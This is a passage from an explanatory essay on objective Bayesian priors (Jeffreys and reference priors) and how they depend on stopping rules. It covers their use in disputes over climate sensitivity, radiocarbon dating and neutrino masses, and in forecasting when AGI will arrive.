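They also propose a hierarchical method, which treats the amount a added to each cell as an unknown. Averaging over the cell probabilities leaves a model in which a is the only unknown, and this model has an ordinary reference prior. The data then help to choose a. With two observations in one cell and one in another, the likelihood is highest when a is about 0.0014, close to their recommendation, and nearly 60 times lower at Jeffreys's value of ½. The prior for a is also proper, which is unusual for an unknown with no upper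 limit.

Each of these methods needs an extra choice, such as the family of priors, the list of quantities that matter or how to average the mismatches. For normal models with several levels, they use a different criterion and recommend a prior about as spread out as possible without producing estimates that some other method would always beat.

In small models, tailoring the prior to the quantity of interest may not be worth the trouble. In *The Case for Objective Bayesian Analysis*, Berger (2004) describes a psychiatrist who wanted to know the probability that a patient with a positive test has a disease, which depends on three unknown proportions. Berger suggested a separate Jeffreys prior for each proportion, although he thought this probably wasn't the optimal choice for that quantity. In simulations with 20 patients per proportion, the 95% intervals missed the true value between 4.7%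 and 5.6% of the time, close to the intended 5%. The three standard methods missed it between 0.2% and 5.3% of the time across cases.

### What the prior represents

In the dialogue with Irony and Singpurwalla, Bernardo calls reference priors "merely positive functions" that produce posteriors, and says that one should not interpret them as probability distributions. He thinks of probability as personal belief, but he doesn't present a reference prior as anybody's opinion. He wouldn't always bet according to a reference posterior, because his own beliefs might be quite different.

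In his view the posterior answers a "what if" question: what could one conclude about this quantity if one's prior knowledge were such that the data dominated? Changing the quantity or the experiment changes the question, and so may change the prior. He replied to Dawid that the contradictions would be devastating if the priors described one person's beliefs, but that the priors are part of a sensitivity analysis, a check on how much the conclusion depends on the prior. He accepts that an actual decision needs a single prior, and suggests comparing it with several reference priors to reveal its assumptions.

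This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it limits how a forecaster can use the result. To decide how much to spend on preparing for an event, she needs her actual probability. A reference posterior gives the probability she would have if she had started from a state of knowledge that she may not be in.

Dennis Lindley, a leading subjectivist, took a prior to be a person's real opinion. His more basic complaint was that the prior should come from what someone knows about the quantity, but here it comes from the model of the data. Following Bruno de Finetti, he said that the method treats θ as a Greek letter, ignoring what it stands for. A yes-or-no trial gets the same prior whether it concerns the sex of a baby or the fall of a coin. He accepted one defence, that nobody has good methods for stating an opinion about many parameters at once. He thought reference priors might be a sensible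 substitute until such methods exist, but he would rather fund research into the methods.

Bernardo replied that most parameters in complex models have no physical meaning, so nobody can hold an opinion about them. Berger adds that subjective priors are consistent only in theory. An expert who spent three hours stating her opinions about all five parameters of a pair of correlated variables would almost certainly arrive at a different prior for the correlation than if she had spent the three hours on the correlation alone. He had worked on a study of car fuel economy with about 3,000 parameters, in which different experts' priors almost never overlapped.

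But in the same study, some parameters had effectively no data, and for those Berger's team asked the engineers for their opinions, at great expense, instead of using an objective prior. A forecaster of an unprecedented event is closer to that situation than to those where reference priors do well.

Lindley also pointed out that two statisticians who ask the same question and know the same things will start from different priors if they have different kinds of data. Berger concedes this as a drawback of objectivity, which he thinks can be defined only relative to a model and a goal. He says that in practice the answers hardly differ from one model to another, but he is referring to problems where there are data to analyse.

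## Why does the prior depend on which observations are planned?

Lindley's two statisticians had different data, but Jeffreys's rule can also give different answers to two people with the same data if they planned to collect it differently. The rule, like Bernardo's method, averages over every result an experiment could have produced, and two experiments that gave the same result can differ in what else they could have produced.

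### One success in ten trials

Suppose two people each run yes-or-no trials with the same unknown chance p of success, and each sees nine failures and then a success. One had planned to run ten trials and count the successes, while the other had planned to stop at the first success.

Under the ten-trial plan, the probability of exactly one success is 10p(1 − p)⁹, because the success could come on any of the ten trials. Under the other plan, the probability of needing ten trials is p(1 − p)⁹. The factor of 10 doesn't depend on p, so it cancels in the posterior, and the data support the same values of p under both plans.

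The priors are different, though. Sun and Berger (2008), in *Objective Bayesian analysis under sequential experimentation*, explain how a stopping rule changes Jeffreys's prior. If N is the number of independent observations the experiment ends up with, the information in the whole experiment is

I_total(p) = E(N) × I(p),

where I(p) is the information in one observation and E(N) is the average of N for that value of p. Jeffreys's prior therefore gains a factor of √E(N). If the plan is for ten trials, E(N) is 10 whatever p is, so the factor cancels and the prior is Beta(1/2, 1/2). Waiting for a success takes 1/p trials on average, which adds a factor of 1/√p:

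prior(p) ∝ p^(−1) (1 − p)^(−1/2)

| Plan | Posterior | Posterior mean of p | Chance that p is below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten trials | Beta(1.5, 9.5) | 13.6% | 44% |
| Stop at the first success | Beta(1, 9.5) | 9.5% | 63% |

These models have only one unknown, so the reference priors are the same as Jeffreys's and give the same answers.

The prior depends on how the expected number of trials varies with the success probability p. Planning a thousand trials instead of ten therefore leaves it unchanged, as does planning to stop at the third success instead of the first.

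When observations depend on each other, Jeffreys's prior can change with the number planned, even if that number is fixed in advance. Kass and Wasserman discuss a series in which each reading is ρ times the previous one plus fresh noise. When ρ is large, later readings swing widely and carry much more information about ρ than early ones. If the series starts at zero, Jeffreys's prior is about 2.2 times as dense at ρ = 1 as at ρ = 0 for a plan of ten readings, and about 7.1 times as dense for a plan of a hundred.

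### Counting events or timing them

A forecaster who knows only that the average wait for an event is between 1 and 100 years faces the same problem before she has seen any data. If she plans to count the events in a fixed period, Jeffreys's prior gives a 76% chance that the average wait is under ten years. If she plans to measure the time until the next event, it gives 50%. Sun and Berger's factor explains the difference. Waiting for an event takes 1/λ years on average, where λ is the yearly rate of events, and multiplying λ^(−1/2) by the square root of that time gives 1/λ.

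Suppose she sees one event in ten years. She might have planned to watch for exactly ten years, or to watch until the first event. The likelihood is proportional to λe^(−10λ) in both cases. The table shows how much her conclusions differ between the two plans, both with these data and with twenty times as much.

| Chance that the average wait is under 10 years | Planned to count | Planned to time |
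|---|---|---|
| Before any data | 76% | 50% |
| One event in 10 years | 59% | 41% |
| Twenty events in 200 years | 51% | 47% |

For the last row, the timing plan is to keep watching until the twentieth event.

### The likelihood principle

Many statisticians think that the plan shouldn't matter once the data are in. The likelihood principle, as Berger (2024) states it in *Learning Statistics From Counterexamples*, formalizes this view. It holds that all the information an experiment gives about an unknown is in the likelihood function for the observed data, and that two proportional likelihood functions contain the same information. A stopping rule only multiplies the likelihood by a constant, so the principle implies that the reasons for stopping are irrelevant.

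Berger illustrates this with two scientists who watch a student run yes-or-no trials and want to know whether the chance of success is above one half. Both tell her to stop after 9 successes and 3 failures. One had planned to stop after twelve trials and gets a p-value of 0.073, where a p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the chance of success is exactly one half. The other had planned to stop at the third failure and gets 0.034. By the usual 0.05 standard, only the second result is significant, although the scientists saw the same data and differed only in stopping plans they never told the student.

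Berger uses the story against classical tests, but Jeffreys's rule has a milder form of the same problem. It gives a posterior mean for the chance of success of 73% if the scientist planned twelve trials and 76% if the scientist planned to stop at the third failure. Berger knows this conflict well, having helped to develop reference priors and written a monograph on the likelihood principle with Robert Wolpert.

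In 1962 Allan Birnbaum derived the likelihood principle from two ideas that, according to Berger, almost everyone accepted at the time. The first is that conclusions should depend on the measuring instrument someone actually used, not on others she might have been given. The second is that a summary of the data is as good as the data itself if it keeps everything relevant to the unknown quantity.

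A subjective Bayesian obeys the likelihood principle because her prior expresses what she knows about p, and the data enter Bayes's theorem only through the likelihood. Lindley calls the principle central to the Bayesian approach and objects that the default prior for a yes-or-no trial changes with the stopping rule. A decision about when to stop tossing a coin gives no information about its bias. In the comments printed with Irony and Singpurwalla's dialogue, Dawid adds that any default prior that depends on the model must violate the principle.

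Taken literally, Jeffreys's rule can make the prior depend on facts that have little to do with the parameter. Berger describes a scientist who wants to know whether a normal mean is zero. He takes 100 observations, will take 100 more if the result isn't significant, and will take a third 100 if it still isn't and his grant is renewed. The expected number of observations depends on the chance of renewal, so his Jeffreys prior for the mean does too.

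Kass and Wasserman point out that when someone combines experiments, the posterior under this rule can also depend on which experiment she analyses first. Suppose she plans ten trials and gets one success, then continues until the next success, which takes five more trials. If she starts with the prior for the ten trials and updates it on all the results, the posterior mean of p is 15.6%. If she starts with the prior for the wait instead, it is 12.9%. Treating the two experiments as one design gives an answer in between, but then she would need to know about the second experiment before she could analyse the first. Lindley thinks this goes against how science works, because scientists are supposed to enter each experiment with the knowledge from the last. Bernardo doubts that one would always want to carry that knowledge over, since too much has usually changed between experiments.

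### Is the plan evidence?

Not everyone accepts the likelihood principle. *Who is allowed to cheat* (2013), a frequentist blog post, argues that a stopping rule is more than an intention because it changes how well a test can detect an error. An experimenter who keeps sampling until the average is significantly different from zero will eventually get a significant result even if the true mean is zero, so her result is much weaker evidence than it looks.

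Stopping at the first success has a similar effect. The obvious estimate of p is the number of successes divided by the number of trials. If the true p is 10%, this estimate averages 10% with ten planned trials but about 26% with stopping at the first success, because a success on the first or second trial gives an estimate of 100% or 50%. The lower posterior mean of 9.5% can be seen as a correction for this bias. Bunouf and Lecoutre (2006), in *Bayesian priors in sequential binomial design*, find that the correction Jeffreys's rule makes to the posterior is proportional to the bias the stopping rule causes in this estimate.

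Sun and Berger tested how well the correction works. If a posterior is well calibrated, the true p should lie below its 5% point in 5% of experiments. They set p to 10% and sampled until the second success. The true value lay below the 5% point 11.4% of the time with the prior for a fixed number of trials, and 5.2% of the time with the prior for the plan they used. When they sampled until the thirtieth success, the figures were 6.2% and 5.1%. Neither prior came close to 5% when p was 50% and sampling stopped at the second success.

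This is good evidence for anyone who cares how a method performs over many uses of the same plan. A follower of the likelihood principle will reply that she has one data set and wants to know what she can infer from it about p, so the data she might have had are irrelevant. I don't see how a calculation could settle this, since the two sides disagree about what to calculate.

Bunouf and Lecoutre also defend the dependence on Bayesian grounds. They argue that the design, including the stopping rule, is part of the evidence available before sampling and so belongs in the prior. This is sometimes true, because people choose designs for reasons, but those reasons often support the opposite change to the one Jeffreys's rule makes. Someone who plans to sample until a success probably expects one soon, which is a reason to give more weight to large values of p. The rule instead shifts so much weight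 towards small values that the total near zero is infinite. Bernardo's remedy is to set a lower limit on p, since the plan only makes sense if success is possible. This makes the prior proper, but it still favours small values.

A more modest defence is that the design is part of the model. Consonni and colleagues describe a common view that an objective method should use only the information in the statistical model. The number of successes in ten trials and the number of trials until the first success have different probability distributions, so they belong to different models, and the method doesn't require them to share a prior. This defence describes the rule fairly but doesn't give Lindley a reason to want it.

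Bernardo accepts that the prior depends on the planned observations, because he treats a reference posterior as a standard of comparison and not a belief. On that view, 13.6% and 9.5% are answers to different questions and don't contradict each other. But if someone asks the forecaster how likely it is that the average wait is under ten years, she can't answer that it depends on whether she plans to count events or time the waits between them.

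The last defence is that the effect of the plan fades as data accumulate. For yes-or-no trials, the posteriors under the two plans differ by exactly half a success. After s successes and f failures, the posterior is Beta(s + ½, f + ½) if the number of trials was fixed in advance, and Beta(s, f + ½) if the plan was to stop at the s-th success. With 10 successes in 100 trials, the posterior means are 10.4% and 10.0%, and with 100 in 1,000 they differ by less than 0.05 percentage points. The difference matters most when no successes have been observed, which is the usual position in forecasts of AGI.

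### What the rules are invariant to

When people say that Jeffreys's rule is invariant, they can mean more than the mathematics supports. It guarantees the same beliefs after the following changes:

- **Re-expressing the unknown**, for instance as a wait instead of a rate. With reference priors, the quantity of interest also has to stay the same.
- **Re-expressing the data in any one-to-one way**, such as recording waits in days or taking their logarithms. This multiplies the probability density of the data by a factor that doesn't involve the unknown, so the slope of its logarithm stays the same, and so does the Fisher information.
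- **Summarizing the data without losing anything relevant to the unknown.** If events come as a Poisson process and the forecaster watches for a fixed decade, it makes no difference whether she writes down the date of each event or only the total.

The rule can lead to different beliefs under another design or another family of distributions. The table shows how such changes affect the forecaster's 76%. In the row with clusters, the yearly counts follow a geometric distribution, which has the same average as the Poisson but varies more.

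| Change to the original plan of counting events | Chance that the average wait is under 10 years |
|---|---|
| Work with the wait instead of the rate | 76% |
| Write down the dates as well as the total | 76% |
| Count for 20 years instead of one | 76% |
| Note only whether each year had any event | 74% |
| Assume that events come in clusters | 73% |
| Time the next event instead of counting | 50% |

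The small changes in the middle of the table are reassuring, but nothing in the rule keeps them small, as the last row shows.

Jaynes's method gives 1/λ, and 50%, whether the forecaster counts or times, so it is consistent with the likelihood principle in this case. But it can give a different prior when someone re-expresses the data. Kass and Wasserman give an example, which they credit to Peter McCullagh, using the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very long tails. For a Cauchy distribution with centre μ and width σ, extending Jaynes's reasoning to shifts of location and changes of scale gives the prior 1/σ. If one replaces every observation by its reciprocal, the data still follow a Cauchy distribution, with a new centre and width. Applying the same reasoning to the reciprocals and translating back gives 1/(σ(μ² + σ²)) instead. Jeffreys's determinant rule gives 1/σ² in both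 cases.

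## Did these priors settle disputes in other sciences?

Researchers have proposed Jeffreys priors or reference priors in disputes over how much carbon dioxide warms the planet, how old archaeological finds are, and how the masses of neutrinos are ordered. In each dispute, people with much the same measurements reached different answers because they disagreed about which quantity to assume ignorance about.

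### How much does the climate warm?

Equilibrium climate sensitivity is the eventual rise in global temperature if the carbon dioxide in the air doubles. Another way to describe the same unknown is feedback strength, the extra heat the Earth sheds to space for each degree of warming. A doubling traps about 3.7 watts per square metre, so

sensitivity = 3.7 / feedback.

Climate sensitivity is inversely proportional to feedback, as an average wait is to a rate, so flat priors on the two disagree in the same way. If the sensitivity lies between 1 and 20 °C, a flat prior on sensitivity gives a 74% chance that it exceeds 6 °C, while a flat prior on feedback gives 12%.

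In 2005 David Frame, Myles Allen and colleagues showed how much the choice of prior matters when they estimated climate sensitivity by comparing a simple climate model with twentieth-century warming. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC (2007), reports that their 5–95% range was 1.2 to 11.8 °C with a prior flat in sensitivity. The range was 1.2 to 5.2 °C when they used a prior flat in the transient response, which is the warming at the moment carbon dioxide doubles if it rises by 1% a year.

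Only the top of the range moved, because the observations are barely enough to tell high sensitivities apart. Sensitivities of 1 and 2 °C correspond to feedbacks of 3.7 and 1.85, a gap of 1.85, while sensitivities of 9 and 10 °C correspond to 0.41 and 0.37, a gap of 0.04. A satellite study by Forster and Gregory, which the IPCC also cites, could measure feedback only to within about 1.4.

Frame and colleagues proposed choosing the prior according to the quantity being forecast. They would use a prior flat in sensitivity to estimate climate sensitivity, and one flat in the transient response to predict temperatures over the coming decades. The IPCC's 2007 report adopted a flat prior on the quantity being estimated as its default. This changed Forster and Gregory's range for sensitivity from 1.0–4.1 °C, under a prior roughly flat in feedback, to 1.2–14.2 °C.

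The climate scientists James Annan and Julia Hargreaves replied in *Can we believe in high climate sensitivity?* that this rule contradicts itself. They imagine measuring a quantity X as 2, with a standard error of 0.5. With a flat prior on X, the chance that X exceeds 3 is 2.3%. Under the rule, someone who wants to know X⁴ should instead use a flat prior on X⁴, which puts the chance that X⁴ exceeds 81 at 7.8%, even though this is the same event. Someone who held both beliefs would pay 0.97 for a bet that returns 1 if X is below 3, and 0.07 for a bet that returns 1 if X⁴ is above 81. She would spend 1.04 and get back only 1.

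A reference prior avoids this contradiction because X and X⁴ are one-to-one versions of the same quantity, but it does not avoid the conflicts Dawid pointed out between questions about different quantities.

Annan and Hargreaves also object to the upper limit that a flat prior on sensitivity needs. As sensitivity grows, feedback approaches zero, a value the satellite data never quite rule out, so the posterior is improper without a limit. A rough calculation with Forster and Gregory's estimate puts the 95% bound at about 8 °C if the prior stops at 10, 17 °C if it stops at 20, and 44 °C if it stops at 50.

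They conclude that no prior on sensitivity represents ignorance and that researchers should use one they believe. They took a prior from an earlier survey of climate experts and updated it on the satellite data, which gave a range of 1.2 to 3.6 °C. They chose an analysis published more than ten years after the survey to avoid counting the same evidence twice. When they tried a prior with much more weight on extremes, including a 15% chance of more than 6 °C, the range widened only to 1.3 to 4.2 °C. This is good evidence that the fat tail in earlier results came mostly from the flat prior.

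### Lewis's Jeffreys priors

Nic Lewis, an independent researcher, also rejected the flat prior, but he wanted the answer to depend on a study's data alone. According to Skeptical Science, his 2013 study revised an analysis by Chris Forest and colleagues, which had given a range of 2.1 to 8.9 °C with a flat prior. He then turned to Frame's study and described what he found in *Paper justifying AR4’s use of a uniform prior for estimating climate sensitivity* (Lewis 2014). AR4 is the IPCC's 2007 report.

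Frame's climate model had two unknowns, climate sensitivity and the rate at which heat mixes into the ocean. Using the Jeffreys prior for both, Lewis got a median sensitivity of 2.4 °C, or 2.2 °C after he corrected an error in the ocean data. A flat prior on both unknowns raised the median by almost half and nearly tripled the 95% bound.

The Jeffreys prior looks strange as a statement of belief. For a middling rate of ocean mixing, its density at a climate sensitivity of 5 °C is less than a hundredth of its peak, which is at low sensitivity and slow mixing. Lewis concedes that most climate scientists would call it ridiculous. He answers that the shape reflects how informative the data are at each value, not what anyone knows about the climate. In *Pitfalls in climate sensitivity estimation* (2015), he calls such priors "conversion factors between data and parameter spaces".

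As a check, Lewis also used profile likelihood, which needs no prior. It scores each sensitivity by how well that value fits the data when the other unknown is set to its best-fitting value. The results were very similar, which supports his claim to have reported what can be inferred from these data by frequentist standards. The agreement is weaker evidence that high sensitivities are improbable, because Jeffreys priors tend to give intervals close to frequentist ones anyway.

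*Use of Jeffreys prior in estimating climate sensitivity* (2015), a post on a statistics blog, argues against Lewis that a prior is "a model of the world", just as the likelihood is, and that there is no reason to treat the likelihood as more objective. I find this persuasive for climate policy, where people need to know how likely severe warming is given everything known, not just one study's data.

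Lewis found that Frame's team had used probability distributions where they needed likelihoods. In *Correction to: "Constraining climate forecasts"*, Frame, Booth and colleagues (2014) thank him for pointing out the error and raise their upper bound under the flat prior from 11.6 to 14.5 °C. They stand by their main conclusion that prior assumptions explain much of the difference between published upper bounds. They add that their option of a prior that is flat in the observations closely approximates the Jeffreys prior. Allen had already argued for the Jeffreys prior in Jewson, Rowlands and Allen (2010), *Objective Probabilistic Forecasts of Future Climate Based on Jeffreys' Prior*.

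### From the prior to the likelihood

In 2020 a large group led by Steven Sherwood estimated climate sensitivity by combining evidence from the physics of feedbacks, the historical record and past climates. Their baseline used broad flat priors on the individual feedbacks, and they tested a flat prior on sensitivity as an alternative. Their baseline range was 2.3 to 4.7 °C, according to Skeptical Science, and their robustness tests stayed within 2.0 to 5.7 °C.

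| Analysis | Prior | 5–95% range, °C |
|---|---|---|
| Frame and colleagues, 2005 | Flat in sensitivity | 1.2–11.8 |
| Frame and colleagues, 2005 | Flat in transient response | 1.2–5.2 |
| Forster and Gregory | Roughly flat in feedback | 1.0–4.1 |
| Forster and Gregory, converted by the IPCC | Flat in sensitivity | 1.2–14.2 |
| Annan and Hargreaves | Survey of experts | 1.2–3.6 |
| Sherwood and colleagues, 2020 | Flat in individual feedbacks | 2.3–4.7 |

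Lewis published a reanalysis in 2022 using a prior computed from the statistical model of all the evidence, and found a lower and narrower range than Sherwood's. This method has the drawback Lindley complained of, since Lewis holds that one can't, in general, use the posterior from one study as the prior for the next.

*Addressing misconceptions about climate sensitivity research* (Lewis, 2025) recounts that the argument continued in 2024, when Sherwood and Forest questioned whether anyone had narrowed the uncertainty since 2020 and challenged several parts of Lewis's analysis. In this formal reply, Lewis maintains that Sherwood's group made errors, particularly in estimating likelihoods, and that their method made high sensitivities look less compatible with the historical record than they are.

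The Jeffreys prior didn't end the dispute, and much of the disagreement is now about the likelihood. The rule can't settle that because it takes the likelihood as given, so two people who disagree about how the data relate to the sensitivity will also compute different Jeffreys priors.

### How old is an archaeological find?

Living things take in carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon, and stop when they die. A laboratory can measure how much is left and express it as a radiocarbon age. The amount of carbon-14 in the air has varied, so archaeologists need a calibration curve to turn the radiocarbon age into a calendar date. On some stretches the curve is nearly flat, so organisms that died a century apart have almost the same radiocarbon age.

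*Bayesian Analysis of Radiocarbon Dates* (Bronk Ramsey, 2009) describes the most widely used method of radiocarbon calibration as a simple application of Bayesian statistics. For a single object, the method usually starts from a prior that is flat in calendar years. Lewis criticized this practice in April 2014. *Bayesian parameter estimation* (Lewis, 2016) restates his argument that a flat prior on calendar age is unsound for an isolated object because it adds information beyond the measurement. He proposed the Jeffreys prior instead.

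Let c(t) be the radiocarbon age that the curve gives for the calendar date t, and suppose that the measurement has a normal error with standard deviation σ. The Fisher information about t is (c′(t)/σ)², where c′ is the slope of the curve, so

prior(t) ∝ |c′(t)|.

The prior follows the slope of the calibration curve. Suppose an object comes from some time in a span of 1,000 years, and that 200 of those years lie on a stretch where the slope is a tenth of its normal value. A flat prior gives this stretch a probability of 20%. The Jeffreys prior gives it

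(200 × 0.1) / (800 × 1 + 200 × 0.1) = 20/820, or 2.4%.

Nothing suggests that the object avoided those years. The prior is low there because the laboratory would find it hard to tell them apart.

Now suppose the stretch runs from year 400 to year 600, measurements have a standard error of 30 years, and the reading matches year 500 exactly. The probability that the object comes from the stretch is then 78% with the flat prior and 26% with the Jeffreys prior.

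Both numbers are right about some long run of cases. If archaeologists dated a great many objects spread evenly over the 1,000 years, 78% of those with this reading would come from the flat stretch. If a laboratory instead measured one object over and over, the Jeffreys prior would give 95% intervals that contained the true date 95% of the time, whatever that date was. With the flat prior, this share depends on the date:

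| Share of 95% intervals that contain the true date | Flat in calendar years | Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|
| Object from year 500, in the middle of the stretch | 99% | 95% |
| Object from year 380, just outside it | 91% | 95% |

The agreement is exact in this example because the curve always rises. Real calibration curves also fall in places, so one radiocarbon age can match several separate dates, and the Jeffreys prior's guarantee is then no longer exact.

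Lewis accepts the flat prior when it describes a real population. In *Objective Bayesian parameter estimation* (2016), he contrasts values drawn at random from a known distribution with a single value that is fixed but unknown, and proposes objective priors for the single value. The choice of prior then depends on whether an archaeologist sees the object as one of many or as the only one of its kind. Many people commented on his 2014 article, and not all the commenters agreed with him.

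I think the flat prior is the better starting point for most single finds. An archaeologist who knows only that a bone dates from some time in a thousand-year span has no reason to expect fewer bones from years that are hard to tell apart because of how the carbon-14 in the air was changing. The frequency guarantee is useful, but it describes repeated measurements of one bone, and she wants to know when this bone's owner died.

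But flat priors on calendar dates can also mislead when there are many of them. Suppose 20 objects come from one site, and each has its own flat prior over the 1,000 years. The expected time between the oldest and the youngest is then 19/21 of the span, about 905 years, so together the priors strongly favor a long period of use. *New Methods and Critical Aspects in Bayesian Mathematics for 14C Calibration* warns that flat priors can bias results, and says that researchers had studied no other prior for two samples whose order in the ground is known. One remedy is to model how the objects came to be at the site and put a prior on the length of its use. Another is to treat all the dates as draws from one unknown distribution, which the data help to determine. Neither remedy derives its prior from the slope of the calibration curve, and in both the important choice is the model of the site.

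### Which neutrinos are heavier?

Neutrinos are very light particles with three different masses. Experiments on neutrinos that change type in flight measure the differences between the squares of the masses, but not the masses themselves. One difference is about 34 times as large as the other, so two of the masses are close together and the third is farther away. Physicists want to know whether the close pair is lighter than the third mass, which is called the normal hierarchy, or heavier, which is called the inverted hierarchy.

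Cosmology limits the sum of the neutrino masses, because heavier neutrinos would have smoothed out more of the structure in the universe. *Objective Bayesian analysis of neutrino masses and hierarchy* (Heavens and Sellentin, 2018) uses an upper limit of 0.12 electronvolts (eV) on the sum, at 95% probability. The gaps between the masses require a sum of at least about 0.06 eV in the normal hierarchy and 0.10 eV in the inverted one. The limit therefore leaves less room for the inverted hierarchy, but how much this counts against it depends on the prior.

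In 2017 Fergus Simpson and colleagues found odds of 42 to 1 for the normal hierarchy. They assumed that the logarithms of the three masses come from one normal distribution, whose centre and spread the data help determine. Heavens and Sellentin list much weaker results from others. Two groups that used a flat prior on the lightest mass found odds of 1.5 to 1. Vagnozzi and colleagues, who used a flat prior on the sum of the masses, found 1.8 or 3.3 to 1, depending on the cosmological limit. Long and colleagues put their prior on the matrix that generates the masses and found higher odds than Simpson's.

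Logarithms make such a difference because the inverted hierarchy requires two nearly equal masses. If the lightest neutrino has almost no mass, the other two must be about 0.0498 and 0.0505 eV, within 1.5% of each other, which would seem a remarkable coincidence to someone unsure of each mass's order of magnitude. The normal hierarchy doesn't require this coincidence, since its close pair can be about 0 and 0.009 eV, which are far apart on a logarithmic scale.

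Heavens and Sellentin wanted a prior that contributed as little as possible, so they computed a reference prior. The data consist of three independent measurements, of the two gaps and the sum, each with a roughly normal error of constant size. As with a normal mean, the prior for each is flat. The order of the parameters doesn't matter because the measurements are independent, so there is only one reference prior. Converted to the masses, it is proportional to

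m₁m₂ + m₁m₃ + m₂m₃.

The prior is zero when all the neutrino masses are zero and rises as they grow. Heavens and Sellentin interpret this as a description of the experiments, which measure the masses more precisely when they are large, rather than as an opinion that neutrinos are probably heavy.

Their odds were 5.1 to 1 for the normal hierarchy, and most of this comes from the cosmological evidence, which they describe by a normal curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.06 eV. About 16.2% of the curve lies above the smallest sum that the normal hierarchy allows, and about 4.7% lies above the smallest sum for the inverted one, a ratio of 3.4. The experiments on the gaps also fit the normal hierarchy slightly better, by a factor of about 1.5, which brings the odds to 5.1. If the standard deviation is 0.07 eV, the odds fall to 4.0.

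The arbitrary constant of an improper prior cancels in this comparison because both hierarchies have the same three unknowns and the same prior. Heavens and Sellentin had to set an upper limit of 0.5 eV on each mass, but the result hardly depends on it.

They call the odds inconclusive, and argue that if analyses of the same data disagree this much because of their priors, the extra certainty must come from the priors. That seems right, but it doesn't show that Simpson's prior was a mistake, because a prior can contain good information. *Neutrino Masses and Mass Hierarchy* (2022), whose subtitle claims evidence for the normal hierarchy, makes this case. Physicists generally believe that a single mechanism gives all three neutrinos their mass, and that the masses could span many orders of magnitude. The reference prior leaves out this information, and has to change with every new experiment.

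The paper also suggests using the data to choose between priors, by comparing how probable each prior makes the observations. This is legitimate for proper priors, but three neutrino masses are a very small sample for learning the centre and spread of a distribution, so assumptions about that distribution will still matter a great deal.

The reference prior gave physicists a useful standard of comparison, but they then disputed whether to assume a common mechanism for the masses. The 2022 paper shows that they still disagreed four years later. Better measurements could settle the dispute. Heavens and Sellentin calculate that if the normal hierarchy is true and the lightest mass is negligible, measuring the sum of the masses with an uncertainty below 0.025 eV would raise the odds in its favor above about 150 to 1, even with their prior. If the inverted hierarchy is true, a more precise sum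 won't help much, because the normal hierarchy can produce the same sum if its lightest neutrino is heavier. Physicists would then need laboratory experiments that measure the ordering directly.

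## What do these priors say about an event that has not happened yet, such as AGI?

A forecaster of AGI has only a period in which it hasn't arrived, whereas climate scientists, archaeologists and physicists had measurements. Researchers usually date the start of AI research to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, so in 2026 the record is T = 70 years without a success. Suppose the forecaster treats AGI as an event with a constant but unknown rate of λ per year and wants the probability that it arrives within the next t = 10 years.

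If she knew λ, the chance of another t empty years would be e^(−λt). Since she doesn't, she averages this over her posterior, which is the likelihood e^(−λT) times her prior:

P(no event in the next t years) = ∫ e^(−λ(T+t)) prior(λ) dλ / ∫ e^(−λT) prior(λ) dλ

With a flat prior on λ, the two integrals are 1/(T+t) and 1/T. With λ^(−1/2), the Jeffreys prior for counting events over a fixed period, they are √(π/(T+t)) and √(π/T). With the scale-invariant prior 1/λ, both are infinite.

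| Prior on the rate | Chance of AGI within t years | By 2036 | Further wait until the chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1 − T/(T+t) | 12.5% | 70 years |
| λ^(−1/2) | 1 − √(T/(T+t)) | 6.5% | 210 years |
| 1/λ | No proper posterior | Undefined | Undefined |

The prior 1/λ fails because it puts infinite weight on rates close to zero, and a record with no events leaves that weight infinite. In terms of the wait, this prior gives the same weight to an arrival between 70 and 700 years after 1956 as to one between 700 and 7,000 years after, and the same again to each further tenfold range. So the weight between 2026 and any later date is finite, but the weight beyond that date is infinite.

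The forecaster could exclude the slowest rates, but then the answer depends on where she sets the cutoff. If the slowest rate she allows is one event per 1,000 years, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 5.8%. It falls to 1.5% if she allows rates as slow as one event per million years, and to 0.6% if she allows one per trillion years.

If she kept her earlier belief here that the average wait is between 1 and 100 years, the three priors would give 21%, 19% and 17%, so the choice between them would hardly matter. But most of that agreement comes from the 100-year limit, since even the slowest rate it allows gives a 9.5% chance of an event in ten years. Few people could defend such a limit for something that has never happened.

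### How long did anyone plan to watch?

The 6.5% from the Jeffreys prior depends on a plan to count every event over a fixed period. That is an odd plan for AGI, which can arrive for the first time only once. It seems more natural to watch until AGI arrives, or stop after τ years if it hasn't.

Under this plan, the average time spent watching is (1 − e^(−λτ))/λ. By Sun and Berger's rule for stopping times, the Jeffreys prior gains a factor of the square root of that average, which makes it

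prior(λ) ∝ √(1 − e^(−λτ)) / λ

For rates so slow that an event within τ years is unlikely, this is nearly proportional to λ^(−1/2), so the weight near zero is finite and the posterior is proper. For faster rates, it is close to 1/λ. A longer plan extends the 1/λ part to slower rates, and the forecast falls:

| Longest time anyone planned to watch | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|
| 70 years | 5.5% |
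| 1,000 years | 3.3% |
| 10,000 years | 2.2% |
| 1,000,000 years | 1.2% |

Every row uses the same record of 70 years without AGI. The planned period must include those 70 years, so 5.5% is the highest forecast this version of the rule can give. Nobody at Dartmouth set a date for giving up, and such a date would not be evidence of how hard AGI is to build.

Tian, Lewis-Beck and colleagues (2022) explain in *Specifying Prior Distributions in Reliability Applications* that engineers testing how long components last usually stop at a set time, because people have schedules to keep, and that the Jeffreys prior then depends on that time. De Santis, Mortera and Nardi (2001) had already studied such priors in *Jeffreys' Priors for Survival Models with Censored data*, where "censored" refers to components whose exact failure time nobody observed.

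Tian and colleagues prefer a version that applies Jeffreys's rule to each unknown separately. Its density drops almost to zero for values that make even one failure during the test very improbable. They consider this an advantage, because a prior shouldn't give implausible values a noticeable share of the posterior.

This is a good argument for a component that has already failed a few times. In one of their examples, six bearing cages had fractured and 1,697 were still running, so an analyst could reasonably dismiss values under which fractures almost never happen. Even then, a standard interval for the share that would fail by 8,000 hours ran from 2.6% to 99.99%. For AGI, there are no failures or successes to rule out the slow rates. Giving those rates less weight because a 70-year plan would probably miss the event amounts to assuming that the event is not very far off.

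### Davidson's objection

In 2021 Tom Davidson, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, applied several of these priors to AGI in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*. He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since heard only how much effort went into AI each year and that AGI had not arrived.

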